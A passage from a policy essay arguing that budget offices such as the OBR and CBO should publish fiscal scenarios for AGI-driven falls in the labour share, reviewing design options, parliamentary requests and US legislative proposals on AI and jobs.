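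There is also less time. A network founded in January 2027 that worked at the climate network's pace would publish its first scenarios in the middle of 2029, six months before unemployment reaches 12 per cent in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Central banks and supervisors could manage climate scenarios largely among themselves, but AGI threatens the tax base, so finance ministries and fiscal watchdogs would need to take part. AI scenarios may also contain a great deal of good news that a minister could use to justify a tax cut, while climate scenarios contain little.

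### Designs that lower the barriers

The easiest start would be a one- or two-page box in an existing report. The OBR could rerun its wage-share analysis over ten years in its 2027 report, assuming unchanged policy to stay within the law. When the Lords asked about next year's subjects, Josephs said the OBR was "open to ideas". CBO could add a ninth case to its report on alternative scenarios.

Several official bodies could also share one external set of scenarios, as the OBR has borrowed the Bank of England's. The BIS scenarios are a natural base because central banks own the BIS. After the *Nature* retraction, it would be wise to have at least two independent teams calculate the economic effects, none of them working for an AI company. The group should publish a rough first version within months and correct it later.

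A parliamentary request would deal with the problem of priorities. CBO's 2024 report on AI and its September interest-rate test both began with such a request. A committee that wants figures should ask for projections of revenue, spending and debt under a stated fall in the labour share, since a general question about AI is likely to produce another general answer.

Several US proposals would require some forecasting, but mainly of jobs. A bipartisan bill would create an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department, with more AI experts and better long-term forecasts of AI's effects on workers (Nextgov, *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny*, 2025). The Economy of the Future Commission Act would set up a commission on AI and the economy, whose first report would be due within seven months (MeriTalk, 2026). A June discussion draft from Rep. Jay Obernolte's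 office, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), includes employment forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI and a prize for forecasting. In October, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*).

These measures could supply useful data, but a budget office would still need a reason to turn them into projections of tax and debt. In Britain, the 2011 Act already requires the OBR to explain the main risks in every report, but lets the OBR decide which risks are relevant. In the United States, Congress could provide a reason by changing its own rules. *How CBO Supports the Congress* (Swagel, 2024) gives the example of cost estimates that now cover later decades because the House and Senate changed their budget rules.

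A badly designed rule can have almost no effect. The House requires dynamic estimates for bills above a threshold of roughly $70 billion to $100 billion in a single year. Elmendorf and colleagues found that only one of about 2,700 CBO estimates published between 2019 and January 2024 was large enough to qualify. A rule requiring CBO to include an AGI case in its regular report on alternative scenarios would avoid this problem because it would not depend on the size of any bill.
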